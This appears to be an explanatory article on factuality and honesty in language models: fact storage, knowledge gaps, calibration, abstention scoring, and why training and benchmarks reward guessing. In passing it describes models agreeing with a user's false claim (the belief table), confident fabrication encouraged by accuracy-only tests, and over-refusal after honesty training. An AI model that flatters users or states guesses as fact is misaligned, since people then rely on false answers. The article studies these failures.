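# Honesty and factuality in foundation models as they scale: knowledge gaps, grounding and verification

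## What honesty and factuality mean for a language model

A foundation model is a large AI model that developers train on broad data and then adapt to many uses. The best-known kind, the large language model, answers questions in text, and people increasingly rely on those answers for facts. Factuality is how closely a model's statements match the world. Honesty is how closely they match what the model holds to be true and how sure it is. The two often go together, but a model can have either without the other.

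A plausible false statement that a model presents as fact is usually called a hallucination. Developers have two remedies that work from outside the model. Grounding ties an answer to documents that a user supplies or a search tool retrieves when someone asks the question. In verification, a person or program splits the finished text into atomic claims, each a single checkable statement, and checks them against evidence. Much of the research uses neither remedy and tests models closed-book, meaning without search, documents or other tools.

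### How a model comes to hold facts

Training has two main phases. In the first, pretraining, the model learns to predict each next token, which is a word or a piece of one, in an enormous body of text. At every position it assigns a probability to each possible token. The training procedure then adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, so that the token that came next in the text gets a higher probability. This procedure doesn't label sentences as true or false, so the model learns to predict popular myths in the same way as any other text.

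In post-training, developers shape how the model answers. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents both pretraining and post-training in unusual detail for a model with 32 billion parameters (weights). The team pretrained the model on about 5.5 trillion tokens, then in shorter stages on selected data. In post-training, they used examples of good answers, pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that pass a check. The pretraining stages took about 47 days and post-training about 9. Most of what a model knows comes from pretraining, but its habits of answering, such as whether it ever says "I don't know", depend heavily on post-training.

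Current language models are transformers, networks that pass each token through a stack of layers. Much of the recall of facts seems to happen in one kind of layer, the multilayer perceptron. *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features* (2026) explains the mechanism with the name Michael Jordan. The network first merges "Michael" and "Jordan" into one feature, a pattern of internal activity that stands for the basketball player. When that feature is active, the weights leading out of it activate other features, such as "plays basketball" and "Chicago Bulls player", which the network can use in later predictions. The network therefore stores facts about Jordan as connections between patterns rather than as sentences.

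Researchers have tested this picture by altering a model's internal activity and observing how its output changes. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) cites such studies as evidence that MLP layers are the main site of recall. In *MLPs are Hebbians* (2026), swapping one MLP for another changed the facts that a transformer recalled. The account is still open to dispute. In *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) trained a one-layer transformer on random pairings of subjects and attributes, and found the facts in the embeddings, the vectors that represent the subjects. The MLP only selected the requested attribute. When the researchers set up suitable new embeddings, the same MLP worked on entirely new pairings without further training. Because a one-layer network is much simpler than a commercial model, this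 result suggests an alternative explanation but doesn't refute the MLP account.

A model has limited room for facts, wherever it stores them. Allen-Zhu and Li trained models on invented biographies and estimated a capacity of about 2 bits per parameter. A later estimate, based on random sequences, was about 3.6. At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters would hold about 2 gigabytes of facts. Experiments in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026) suggest that the number of facts stored can grow faster than the number of parameters, so neither estimate is a firm limit.

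Parametric knowledge is the set of facts that a model can recall from its weights, without looking anything up. A knowledge gap is a fact that someone asks for but that is missing from this set. Gaps are most likely among long-tail facts, which appear rarely in the training data. A typical example is which US television station first showed the Canadian reality series *To Serve and Protect* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026, *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*).

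A model can also store a fact in its weights and still fail to recall it. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) count a fact as encoded if the model gets it right more than half the time in at least one setting that resembles the original training text. They count it as known only if the model is right more than half the time on each of four questions, which ask for the fact in both directions, with two phrasings for each. By these definitions, a model that can name the club where Oasis played their first gig, but cannot say which famous band played its first gig at that club, has encoded the fact but does not know it.

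### Where statement, belief and world come apart

*Alignment for Honesty* (Yang, Chern and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes world knowledge, facts that people generally accept, from model knowledge, what a particular model has learned. The paper's example is a model whose training text names Abraham Lincoln as the first president of the United States. If the model answers "Lincoln" when asked who the first president was, its answer fits its model knowledge but contradicts world knowledge.

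"Belief" is the usual shorthand for what a model holds true, and it need not imply an inner life. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) uses the word for the answer a model gives consistently when nothing in the prompt pushes it towards another. Under this definition, the question about the first president yields four cases.

| Belief | Statement | Honest? | Factual? | How it could come about |
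|---|---|---|---|---|
| True: Washington | "Washington" (matches belief) | Yes | Yes | An ordinary correct answer |
| True: Washington | "Lincoln" (does not match) | No | No | The user insists on Lincoln and the model goes along |
| False: Lincoln | "Lincoln" (matches belief) | Yes | No | The training text was wrong: an honest mistake |
| False: Lincoln | "Washington" (does not match) | No | Yes | The user insists on Washington and the model goes along: true by luck |

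Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021), in *Truthful AI*, write these relations as implications that must hold for every statement S:

- Honest: if the system states S, it believes S.
- Undeluded: if the system believes S, then S is true.
- Truthful: if the system states S, then S is true.

A system that is both honest and undeluded must therefore be truthful, but a truthful system need not be honest, as the lucky "Washington" shows. A system that never states anything counts as both honest and truthful, whatever it believes, so a useful measure of honesty must also account for how much the model answers.

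The table leaves out a common case, in which the model has no belief on the matter. A model that doesn't know the answer to the television station question can still name a station, because some continuation is always the most probable. The answer doesn't contradict any belief the model holds, but its confidence misleads the reader, because it has the same flat tone as an answer the model would give every time.

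Yang and colleagues call this an unfaithful hallucination, because nothing the model has learned supports it. They would call the sincere "Lincoln" a faithful one. Other papers classify errors differently. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) singles out "confabulations", claims that are both wrong and arbitrary, so the answer can change when the same question is asked again. Asked for the target of the drug sotorasib, a model might name the right protein variant on one run and the wrong one on the next. Yona and colleagues reserve "hallucination" for confident errors, so a wrong answer that is properly hedged does not count.

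### Beliefs or facts as the standard

Researchers disagree on whether to judge a model's honesty against its beliefs or against the facts. Evans and colleagues favour the facts. They argue that a checker can compare a statement with the world, but nobody can reliably read the beliefs of an arbitrary AI system, and a developer who wanted a deceptive system could make it hard to interpret. Also, if training rewards both sincerity and a particular falsehood, a system can satisfy both demands by coming to believe the falsehood. Since no system knows everything, Evans and colleagues would penalise only "negligent" falsehoods, those that AI systems of the time should have been able to recognise as unacceptably likely to be false.

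Ren and colleagues take the other side, arguing that many honesty benchmarks actually measure accuracy. When a test marks answers against the facts, a better-informed model looks more honest even if it contradicts its own beliefs as readily as before. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) adds that it may be unfair to expect truth from a system with limited knowledge, though such a system can always be honest. The AI company Anthropic also bases honesty on belief. In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes the character it wants its Claude models to have, the company asks Claude to sincerely assert only what it believes to be true, according to the honesty clauses quoted in *Model Integrity and Character*.

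The belief standard is hard to apply in practice. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) calls honesty "operationally undefined" where researchers cannot tell what, if anything, a model assesses to be true. *Honesty Testing of LLMs and AI Agents* (2026) narrows the standard by counting as dishonest only explicit claims that conflict with the model's own judgment at the time, leaving out omissions and differences in confidence. This makes the test cleaner, but an overconfident guess can pass it. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (2026) drops beliefs altogether and scores behaviour, such as restraint on questions about invented things or about events after the model's training data ends.

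Both standards miss statements that mislead by implication. Nejati-Mehr, Friedl and Ward (2026), in *Honesty and Its Limits*, borrow an older example of a woman whose new boyfriend asks whether she has seen her ex this week. She truthfully replies that the ex has been ill for two weeks, but doesn't mention that she went on a date with him last night. Her answer is dishonest even though it is true and she believes it. Misleading by implication matters less for short factual questions, because a bare name or date leaves little room for it.

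Yang and colleagues define honesty by what the model knows, but they could not observe that knowledge directly, so they used correct answers as a stand-in, which blurs the two standards. In the version that scored best for honesty, they sampled several answers to each of 8,000 trivia questions, kept the right ones as training examples and replaced each wrong one with an admission of not knowing. A question the model got right nine times in ten therefore produced nine answers and one refusal. Before this training the model, a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, never declined. Afterwards it declined about 68% of the questions it could not answer, but also about 16% of those it had previously got right, and accuracy fell from 73.7% to 68.9%. The method assumes that a wrong answer to a general question is more likely to be made up than to reflect a false belief. When the answer does reflect a false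 belief, the method trains the model to withhold what it believes.

### Abstention, calibration and discrimination

Abstention means declining to answer or saying "I don't know". A model can also answer and give a numerical confidence level, which can be good or bad in two separate ways.

Calibration means that stated confidence matches the share of answers that are correct. In *A Survey on the Honesty of Large Language Models*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) define it formally as the condition that answers with confidence p have probability p of being correct, for every p from 0 to 1. Discrimination is how well confidence separates correct answers from wrong ones. Its standard measure is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer gets higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half.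 A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1.0 is perfect.

Yona and colleagues use a simple example to show that a calibrated model can still fail to discriminate between right and wrong answers. A model that reports 60% confidence on each of 100 answers and gets 60 of them right is perfectly calibrated. But its right and wrong answers all have the same confidence, so all 2,400 pairs of one right and one wrong answer tie. The AUROC is therefore 0.5, and the confidence doesn't help in deciding which answers to check.

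Now suppose the model reports 90% confidence on 50 answers, of which 45 are right, and 30% on the other 50, of which 15 are right. It still gets 60 right and is still perfectly calibrated, but the right answer now has the higher confidence in 1,575 of the 2,400 pairs and ties in 750, which gives an AUROC of about 0.81. A model can also discriminate perfectly and be badly overconfident. This happens if it reports 99% on every right answer and 98% on every wrong one, but is right only 60% of the time.

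Yang and colleagues point out that good calibration does not make a model honest either, because the usual tests of calibration compare the model's confidence with world knowledge. The model that reports 60% confidence on every question does so for the capital of France, even if it would name Paris every time.

### Scoring a test with abstentions

A plain count of correct answers treats a wrong answer and an abstention alike. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, built a closed-book test of 6,000 questions that tells them apart. The instructions tell the model to answer only if it is confident, and a second model sorts the responses into correct (c), partially correct (p), incorrect (i) and abstained (a). If the reference answer is 24.8, for example, "25" is partially correct. Three measures follow:

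- Accuracy = c / (c + p + i + a)
- Hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)
- Net score = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not correct, including abstentions. The net score is the percentage correct minus the percentage wrong, so abstentions count as zero. Here are results for four invented models on a 100-question test with no partially correct answers.

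| Model | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 20 | 30 | 50% | 40% | 30 |
| B | 50 | 50 | 0 | 50% | 100% | 0 |
| C | 80 | 20 | 0 | 80% | 100% | 60 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0% | 0% | 0 |

Model A's hallucination rate of 40% means that it gave a false answer to 20 of the 50 questions it did not get right. Only 20% of all its responses are wrong, and about 29% of the answers it attempts. A model that refuses every question gets the same net score as one that is right half the time and wrong the other half. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge this weakness in the score, which Model D illustrates.

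Models A and C give the same number of false answers, although C knows far more. C has only 20 gaps to A's 50, but it guesses at all of them. Real models differ in the same way. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, showed equal breadth of knowledge, with 38.8% of responses matching the facts. Llama abstained more often and hallucinated in 30% of its responses, against 58.67% for Gemma. Among frontier models, Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* currently lists different models for the highest accuracy and the lowest hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience. More knowledge leaves a model with fewer gaps, but it does not by itself determine whether the model guesses or abstains when it doesn't know the answer.

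## The view that models lack facts and that scale and data will supply them

The simplest explanation of a false answer is that the model never learned the fact. A model without the fact can only guess or abstain, and many guess. On this view, the main solution is to train larger models, which hold more facts, on data from which they can learn those facts better.

More knowledge reduces false answers even if a model guesses just as readily when it doesn't know, because the share of all responses that are wrong equals the hallucination rate multiplied by (1 − accuracy), as those measures are defined above. When Jackson and colleagues launched AA-Omniscience, OpenAI's GPT-5 tied for the highest accuracy, 39%, with a hallucination rate of 81%, so about 49 of every 100 responses were wrong. If a later model knew 80% of the answers and had the same hallucination rate, only about 16 of every 100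 would be wrong.

Researchers tend to defend parts of this view rather than the whole. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Bojie Li (2026) argues that facts, unlike reasoning skills, cannot be compressed into fewer parameters, so a model that stores more facts has to be larger. In *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading*, Lin, Berges and colleagues at Meta (2025) emphasize the training data more. They argue that facts in the weights are faster to use and take fewer resources than facts a system has to look up, and that a model may relate them to one another more easily. Neither Li nor the Meta group claims that missing facts cause most false answers, which would go beyond their results.

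### Recall follows repetition

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, measured how a model's recall of a fact depends on the number of training documents related to it. For the question of which city the poet Dante was born in, they counted the documents that mention both Dante and Florence. This count is rough, since in a sample of 300 questions only a third of the documents counted contained enough to answer the question, and another 27% held something relevant. Accuracy still rose strongly with the count. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, got 25% of questions right when the count was about 10 and more than 55% when it was about 10,000.

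Questions about rare facts do not seem to be harder in themselves, since people who had the background text in front of them did best on those questions. Kandpal and colleagues also tested for causation by training a model with 4.8 billion parameters, then training another after deleting all the relevant documents for a sample of questions. The second model did much worse on questions that had originally had many relevant documents.

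Mallen, Asai and colleagues (*When Not to Trust Language Models*, 2022) ranked subjects by popularity instead of document counts, using the monthly views of each subject's Wikipedia page. Their test, PopQA, has 14,000 questions built from Wikidata, a public database of facts. Larger models did better overall, but most of the gain came from popular subjects. On the 4,000 least popular questions, models with 6 and 20 billion parameters scored 15% and 16%, and a version of GPT-3 scored 19%. Some of the correct answers were probably guesses, since a person's name often suggests their nationality.

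The two papers differ on how much size helps with rare facts. Kandpal and colleagues found that accuracy rises steadily but very slowly with the logarithm of model size. On their trend line, BLOOM would need more than 10<sup>18</sup> parameters to match people on facts with fewer than 100 relevant documents (their introduction gives 10<sup>15</sup>, so the extrapolation is loose). They also doubted that more web text would help much, because separate collections largely cover the same facts.

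Models have since become more accurate on obscure facts. Li wrote a test with seven levels of obscurity and ran it on 93 open models, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters. Each tenfold increase in size raised the score by about 16 percentage points. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 67% on the sixth level, which consisted of questions that a trillion-parameter open model had failed. On the seventh, the best models scored between 22% and 28%, partly by luck.

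The best evidence for scale comes from Li's comparison of 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026. On GPQA Diamond, a test heavy on scientific reasoning, scores for models of a given size rose about 2 points a month. On Li's own test they rose 0.13 points a month, statistically indistinguishable from zero. Engineers have made small models much better at reasoning without increasing their factual knowledge. A weakness of Li's test is that it counts abstentions as failures. Anthropic's Claude Opus fell from 73.5% in version 4.6 to 61.9% in version 4.8, which Li attributes mainly to more frequent refusals.

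Models lack many facts about even famous subjects. In *Head-to-Tail* (2023), GPT-4 answered only 48% of general questions about the most popular group of subjects. Li's results suggest one reason, which is that thousands of texts mention a famous bridge but few give the year it opened. For prominent institutions and places, models recalled the name 73% of the time but the founding year only 47%, whereas for obscure ones the figures were 30% and 26%. Any four-digit number also looks plausible as a year, and between 37% and 47% of responses to questions about years were wrong, compared with under 1% for capitals.

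### How many facts fit

The estimate of 2 bits per parameter comes from Allen-Zhu and Li's *Physics of Language Models* (2024). They trained models of up to half a billion parameters only on invented biographies of up to 20 million people. The people's attributes were random, so a model could not work them out and had to store them.

Choosing one value from D equally likely ones takes log₂ D bits. A birth date, one of 67,200, takes about 16 bits, and an employer, one of 263, takes about 8. The six attributes together (birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and gender) take 47.6 bits per person. If N is the number of people, P the number of parameters, and u the bits of uncertainty per person that remain after training, then, leaving names aside:

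Bits stored per parameter = N × (47.6 − u) / P

Allen-Zhu and Li found that when training showed each fact 1,000 times, the best models stored at least 2 bits per parameter and none stored more than 2.3. This held even for models with no MLP layers, which fits poorly with the theory that models recall facts mainly through those layers. When training showed each fact only 100 times, capacity fell to about 1 bit per parameter. Adding seven junk tokens for every useful token then cut capacity by a further factor of 20. Marking the useful text with a special token reduced that loss to a factor of 2, so the model could pick out the useful data once it was marked.

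Applying these figures to a model with 8 billion parameters means assuming that the law holds for a model 16 times larger than the largest one tested, that all the capacity goes to facts, that storing names takes no capacity, and that a typical fact takes about 8 bits, as in the biographies.

| Training conditions | Bits per parameter | People stored | Facts stored |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 showings, no junk | 2 | 336 million | 2.0 billion |
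| 100 showings, no junk | 1 | 168 million | 1.0 billion |
| 100 showings, seven parts junk | 0.05 | 8.4 million | 50 million |

The first row is 8 billion × 2 = 16 billion bits, divided by 47.6 and multiplied by six facts per person. It supports the optimists, and Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that even 7 billion parameters could hold more than all the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English textbooks. But the last row is more like the web, where many facts appear fewer than 100 times among a great deal of other text. Models may therefore miss rare facts more because the data repeats them too little than because the models lack capacity, and better data could partly substitute for a larger model.

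### Teaching a small model more

Lin and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, on the Wikipedia articles that answer 3,449 obscure questions from a test called SimpleQA. Repeating the articles unchanged raised accuracy from 7% to 16%. Paraphrasing them raised it to 26%, and turning them into questions and answers raised it to 48%.

Their own method, Active Reading, reached 66%, about the same as the original model got when given the right article. The model first proposes ways to study a particular document, such as building a timeline, linking a new fact to an older one or quizzing itself. It then carries out each proposal, and the text it writes becomes training data. Lin and colleagues think the variety of this text explains the gain, because question-and-answer pairs covered the test answers at least as well but the model learned less from them.

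Adding more of Wikipedia made the results worse. They recovered only when training resembled pretraining again, with much larger adjustments to the weights and plenty of ordinary text mixed in. The final model, WikiExpert, trained for four passes over a trillion tokens generated from 6 million articles and a trillion tokens of ordinary text.

| Model | Parameters | SimpleQA | Natural Questions | TriviaQA |
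|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8 billion | 7.3% | 29.0% | 64.3% |
| WikiExpert | 8 billion | 23.5% | 31.2% | 68.5% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 17.1% | 41.5% | 82.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion | 24.9% | 40.0% | 82.9% |

WikiExpert beat a model 50 times its size on the test of obscure facts, but it clearly lost on the other two tests, which ask about better-known things. It also missed three quarters of the questions in SimpleQA. Still, the result qualifies Li's finding about newer models, because it shows that better data can raise recall without a larger model, though the general-purpose models Li tested show little sign of this.

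Partly learned facts can also produce convincing errors. When Lin and colleagues asked an intermediate version of a model who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010, it named Geoffrey Hinton, who won it in a different year.

### New facts in fine-tuning

Supervised fine-tuning, the part of post-training in which a model imitates example answers, is a poor time to teach it new facts. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, first sorted questions by whether Google's PaLM 2-S could already answer them. They asked each question with ten different prompts, sampling repeatedly, and called a fact unknown if the model never got it right. They then fine-tuned the model on sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts.

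The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. As it learned them, it began to miss other questions that it should have been able to answer. (Gekhman and colleagues use "hallucination" for errors of this kind, a narrower sense than the usual one.) A simple equation fitted test accuracy well, in percentage points:

Accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × (known examples learned / all examples) − 8.3 × (unknown examples learned / all examples)

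After fine-tuning only on facts it didn't know, the model correctly answered 95.6% of the questions it had known best if training stopped early, but only 55.8% after 50 passes through the data. Stopping early or removing the unknown examples avoided most of the harm.

Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, found a similar loss in small open models, about 15 points, and traced it to interference between similar names rather than a lack of capacity. New facts about invented places with realistic names damaged what the models knew about real places, while even a million new facts about random strings of characters did almost no damage. Penalising a model for drifting from the outputs of an earlier copy of itself cut the loss to about 2 points, and the model still learned the new facts.

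The mix of new and known facts in training also matters. Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025) found in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* that the damage was worst when every example of one kind of fact, such as what people studied at university, was new to the model. Adding a few known facts near the end of training repaired much of it.

Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, instead removed from the example answers whatever the base model could not consistently recall. They then asked for biographies of 500 people. The share of claims supported by Wikipedia rose from 36% to 56%, and refusals rose from 4 to 252. By their figures, unsupported claims fell from roughly 9,000 to 2,000.

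That result counts against missing knowledge as the main cause, because most of the false claims disappeared even though the model had learned no new facts. But supported claims also fell by about half, from 5,061 to 2,561. A model that had learned more about these people could avoid false claims without giving up so many supported ones, and this remains the best argument for supplying the facts.

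### Gaps that remain at any size

Some facts are not in any training set. A stranger's rent is private, next month's election has not happened yet, and nobody knows Dante's exact date of birth. A larger model has no more information about these facts than a small one.

Other facts are public but rarely repeated. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, asked GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash for share prices, basketball scores and winning lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. Recall was better for recent events and for subjects with more coverage, and the models had not fully learned the lottery numbers for any year. Facts that appear only once in training are also central to a statistical argument about guessing, which the next section explains.

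Changing facts are a further problem. When Davidson and colleagues trained small open models on a new answer to an old question, the models began to give the new answer but still accepted the old one as correct when asked to check it. News articles rarely identify the earlier statement they replace, so more training data may leave both versions in place. A later section covers looking facts up when someone asks, which avoids retraining.

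Models also fail to recall some facts they have encoded, and more storage would do little to fix those failures. According to the online survey *What is Factuality & Hallucination Detection?*, a 2026 study found that frontier models had encoded 95–98% of common facts but failed to recall 25–33% of them.

Defenders of scale can reply that the remainder may be too small to matter. Lin and colleagues ask what it would take to recall all the facts "that we care about", a much smaller set than all facts. People mostly ask about things that others have written about, and most TriviaQA questions concern facts with 100 to 100,000 relevant documents. If a model knew 98% of what its users asked and guessed at the rest as often as GPT-5 did, about 1.6% of its responses would be wrong.

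That may be good enough for casual questions. It is harder to accept in professional work, where the questions are more specialised. AA-Omniscience covers fields such as law and health, and the best models started at 39% on it. The remaining errors would also fall mostly on obscure points, where readers are least likely to notice them.

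## The view that training and tests reward guessing

A missing fact explains why a model can't give the right answer, but not why it gives a wrong one instead of saying it doesn't know. In May 2025, researchers asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of the computer scientist Adam Kalai and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong.

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that pretraining leads a model to produce some false statements even if every sentence in its training text is true. In their view, post-training could remove most of these errors, but models keep guessing because developers compare them on tests that reward a lucky guess and give no credit for admitting ignorance. Three of the four authors worked at OpenAI, and the fourth, Santosh Vempala, at Georgia Tech. A revised version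 appeared in *Nature* as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026).

### From producing statements to classifying them

Some false answers repeat errors in the training text. To exclude these, Kalai and colleagues assume that the training text contains no errors. They then compare producing valid statements with judging whether a given statement is valid. A model that produces only valid statements must in effect be able to tell them from invalid ones, so a model that cannot tell them apart will produce some invalid statements.

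Let X be the set of all plausible texts of some kind, such as statements of people's birthdays. X divides into the valid texts V and the errors E, which contain |V| and |E| texts. An admission of ignorance counts as valid. Let p(x) be the probability of text x in the source of the training data, where errors have probability zero, and let p̂(x) be the probability that the pretrained model produces x. The model's error rate, err, is the probability that it produces a text in E.

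The judging task is a test made up half of valid texts, drawn according to p, and half of errors, picked evenly at random. Any language model can take this test. It labels a text valid if p̂(x) is greater than 1/|E|, and an error otherwise. The share of labels it gets wrong is err<sub>iiv</sub>, where "iiv" stands for "is it valid". Theorem 1 links the two tasks:

err ≥ 2 × err<sub>iiv</sub> − |V|/|E| − δ

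Here δ measures how far the model departs from its training text. If T is the set of texts that the model labels valid, then δ = |p̂(T) − p(T)|, the difference between how often the model produces texts in T and how often they occur in the source.

The proof takes the two kinds of wrong label in turn.

- Errors labelled valid: each has a probability of 1/(2|E|) of coming up in the test, but the model produces it with a probability above 1/|E|. It therefore adds at least twice as much to err as to err<sub>iiv</sub>.
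- Valid texts labelled as errors: suppose these make up 30% of the source text, and so 15% of the test. Apart from the gap δ, the model also produces texts below the threshold 30% of the time. Valid texts can account for at most |V|/|E| of that, because there are only |V| of them and each has a probability of at most 1/|E|. The rest must be errors.

Suppose a model has to state the birthdays of 1,000 people and has learned none of them. Ignoring leap years, there are 1,000 true statements and 364,000 false ones. The model spreads its probability evenly over all 365,000, so each falls just below the threshold of 1/364,000 and the model labels every statement an error. It is therefore wrong about all the valid statements, which make up half the test, so err<sub>iiv</sub> is 0.5. No statement is above the threshold, so δ is 0. The theorem then gives an error rate of at least 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%.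 The actual rate is 364/365, also 99.7%.

### Why pretraining keeps the model calibrated

The same model could avoid every error by always saying "I don't know". This is consistent with the theorem, because δ would then be close to 1 and the lower bound would vanish. The argument therefore depends on δ being small after pretraining.

A small δ is a weak form of calibration, measured against how often texts occur in the source instead of how often answers are correct.

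Pretraining minimises the cross-entropy loss, the average of −log p̂(x) over the training text, which is high when the model gives low probability to texts that do occur. Kalai and colleagues consider multiplying the model's probabilities for all the texts in T by a factor s, then rescaling all its probabilities to sum to 1. They show that at s = 1, the slope of the loss with respect to s has magnitude exactly δ. If δ were not close to zero, a slight change in s would lower the loss, so training would have missed an easy improvement. A model that always said "I don't know" would have a huge loss, because people seldom write that. This account fits measurements on OpenAI's GPT-4, which was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning.

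When δ and |V|/|E| are both small, the error rate depends on how hard the judging task is, which depends on whether there is a pattern to learn. Spelling follows patterns, and models rarely misspell words, but a model that has not seen someone's birthday cannot work it out from other people's. Counting letters also follows a pattern, but one that some models handle poorly. In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK", which it processes as the tokens D, EEP, SEE and K. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the same company, spelled the word out letter by letter and correctly counted one D.

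### Facts that appear only once

A pretrained model's minimum error rate on facts that follow no pattern depends on how many of them are missing from its training text. Nobody can count the missing facts directly, but Alan Turing found a way to estimate their share. The proportion of observations that have occurred exactly once is close to the chance that the next observation will be new. If 20% of the birthdays mentioned in the training text appear only once, about 20% of further mentions would be of birthdays missing from the text.

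Kalai and colleagues call the proportion that appear once the singleton rate, sr. For N training examples and questions with one correct answer each, Theorem 3 states that, with a probability of at least 99%,

err ≥ sr − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where m is the smallest number of wrong answers that any of the questions has, which for birthdays is 364. Leaving out the small terms gives their headline result: if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The small terms do matter for modest amounts of data. With δ at zero, the guaranteed minimum is about 18% for 100 million training examples but only about 8% for a million.

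The errors fall on birthdays the model has never seen, not necessarily on those that appear once, which it may have memorised. Kalai and colleagues prove the result by noting that training cannot depend on an answer missing from the data, so that answer can be treated as if it were picked at random after training. They also describe a calibrated model that memorises everything it has seen and guesses evenly among the possible answers for the rest. Its error rate is almost exactly the singleton rate, so the proven minimum cannot be raised by much.

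The result builds on Kalai and Vempala's *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), which did not consider questions or admissions of ignorance. Their example was online posts about who ate what for lunch, and where. If half of such posts describe a lunch that nobody else mentions, a calibrated model should invent about half of the lunches it describes. *Innovation* (2026) adds that without one of the 2023 paper's regularity assumptions, its lower bound no longer guarantees any hallucination once the training set is large enough.

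The singleton rate gives only a minimum for how often a model hallucinates, and the actual rate can be higher. Books and articles are usually mentioned in many places, such as authors' web pages and catalogues, so their singleton rate should be low. Yet models have been notorious for inventing references. Kalai and Vempala suggest that the cause may be a lack of capacity, the explanation discussed in the previous section.

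Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship on very simple models that predict each item in a list from the one before. They trained the models on 10,000 film facts, each giving an actor, a co-star, a title, a director, a genre and a year. As the share of facts seen only once rose from 0 to 100%, the share of false statements rose from about 0 to about 50%. That is half of what the singleton rate alone would suggest, but miscalibration also rose, which lowers the minimum rate of false statements under the theory. Deliberately miscalibrating the models by repeating as few as 5% of the training examples cut false statements by up to 40%. Both findings broadly support the theory. Kalai and Vempala reviewed the paper for the journal.

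### Why a guess beats "I don't know"

After pretraining, developers no longer need to keep the model close to its training text, so they can teach it to abstain. Kalai and colleagues argue that common tests discourage them from doing so.

If a test gives 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, a model with probability q of being right scores q points on average by answering and none by abstaining. Answering is therefore the better strategy for any q above zero. On 1,000 unknown birthdays, a model that picks dates at random gets about 3 right and states about 997 falsehoods, but still outscores a model that always abstains.

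Two OpenAI models show the effect on SimpleQA. The older o4-mini answered 20.6% of the questions correctly and 76.8% incorrectly. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and only 20.8% incorrectly, because it declined to answer 63.2%. Ranked by accuracy, o4-mini is the better model, although it gave nearly four times as many wrong answers. When the researchers told both models to guess whenever they were unsure, GPT-5-mini answered 21.8% correctly and o4-mini 20.2%, so GPT-5-mini's lower accuracy had come from declining to answer when unsure.

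Kalai and colleagues examined ten benchmarks from four influential leaderboards to find out how common such scoring is. Nine of them, including the science test GPQA and the programming test SWE-bench, give no credit for "I don't know". The exception is WildBench, where a language model grades replies to real user requests on a scale of 1 to 10. "I don't know" might earn 3 or 4 there for not helping the user, while a fair reply with factual errors can earn 5 or 6. Humanity's Last Exam, one of the nine, also reports calibration error, but a model that got every answer wrong with 0% confidence would have a perfect score on that measure.

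Separate tests of hallucination exist, such as AA-Omniscience, which reports a net score. Kalai and colleagues think that adding more of them would not be enough, because a model that abstains would still score lower on most of the tests that developers advertise. They would rather change how the main tests award points.

### Penalties and stated rules

A test can discourage guessing by taking points away for wrong answers. Let a correct answer earn 1 point, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −L. A model with a probability q of being right expects q − L(1 − q) points from answering. This is more than zero only if

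q > t, where t = L/(1 + L)

With a penalty of L = 3 points for a wrong answer, the confidence threshold t is 75%. If a model is 60% sure of its answer, its expected score for answering is 0.6 − 3 × 0.4 = −0.6 points, so it should abstain. Under plain accuracy, where L = 0, the same guess has an expected score of 0.6 points.

| Penalty L | Threshold t | Expected score if 60% sure | Expected score if 80% sure |
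|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain accuracy) | 0% | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 1 (net score) | 50% | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 75% | −0.6 | 0.2 |
| 9 | 90% | −3.0 | −1.0 |

A test can create the same incentive by giving 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and t for answering "I don't know". If t is 0.75, guessing raises the expected score only when the model is more than 75% likely to be right.

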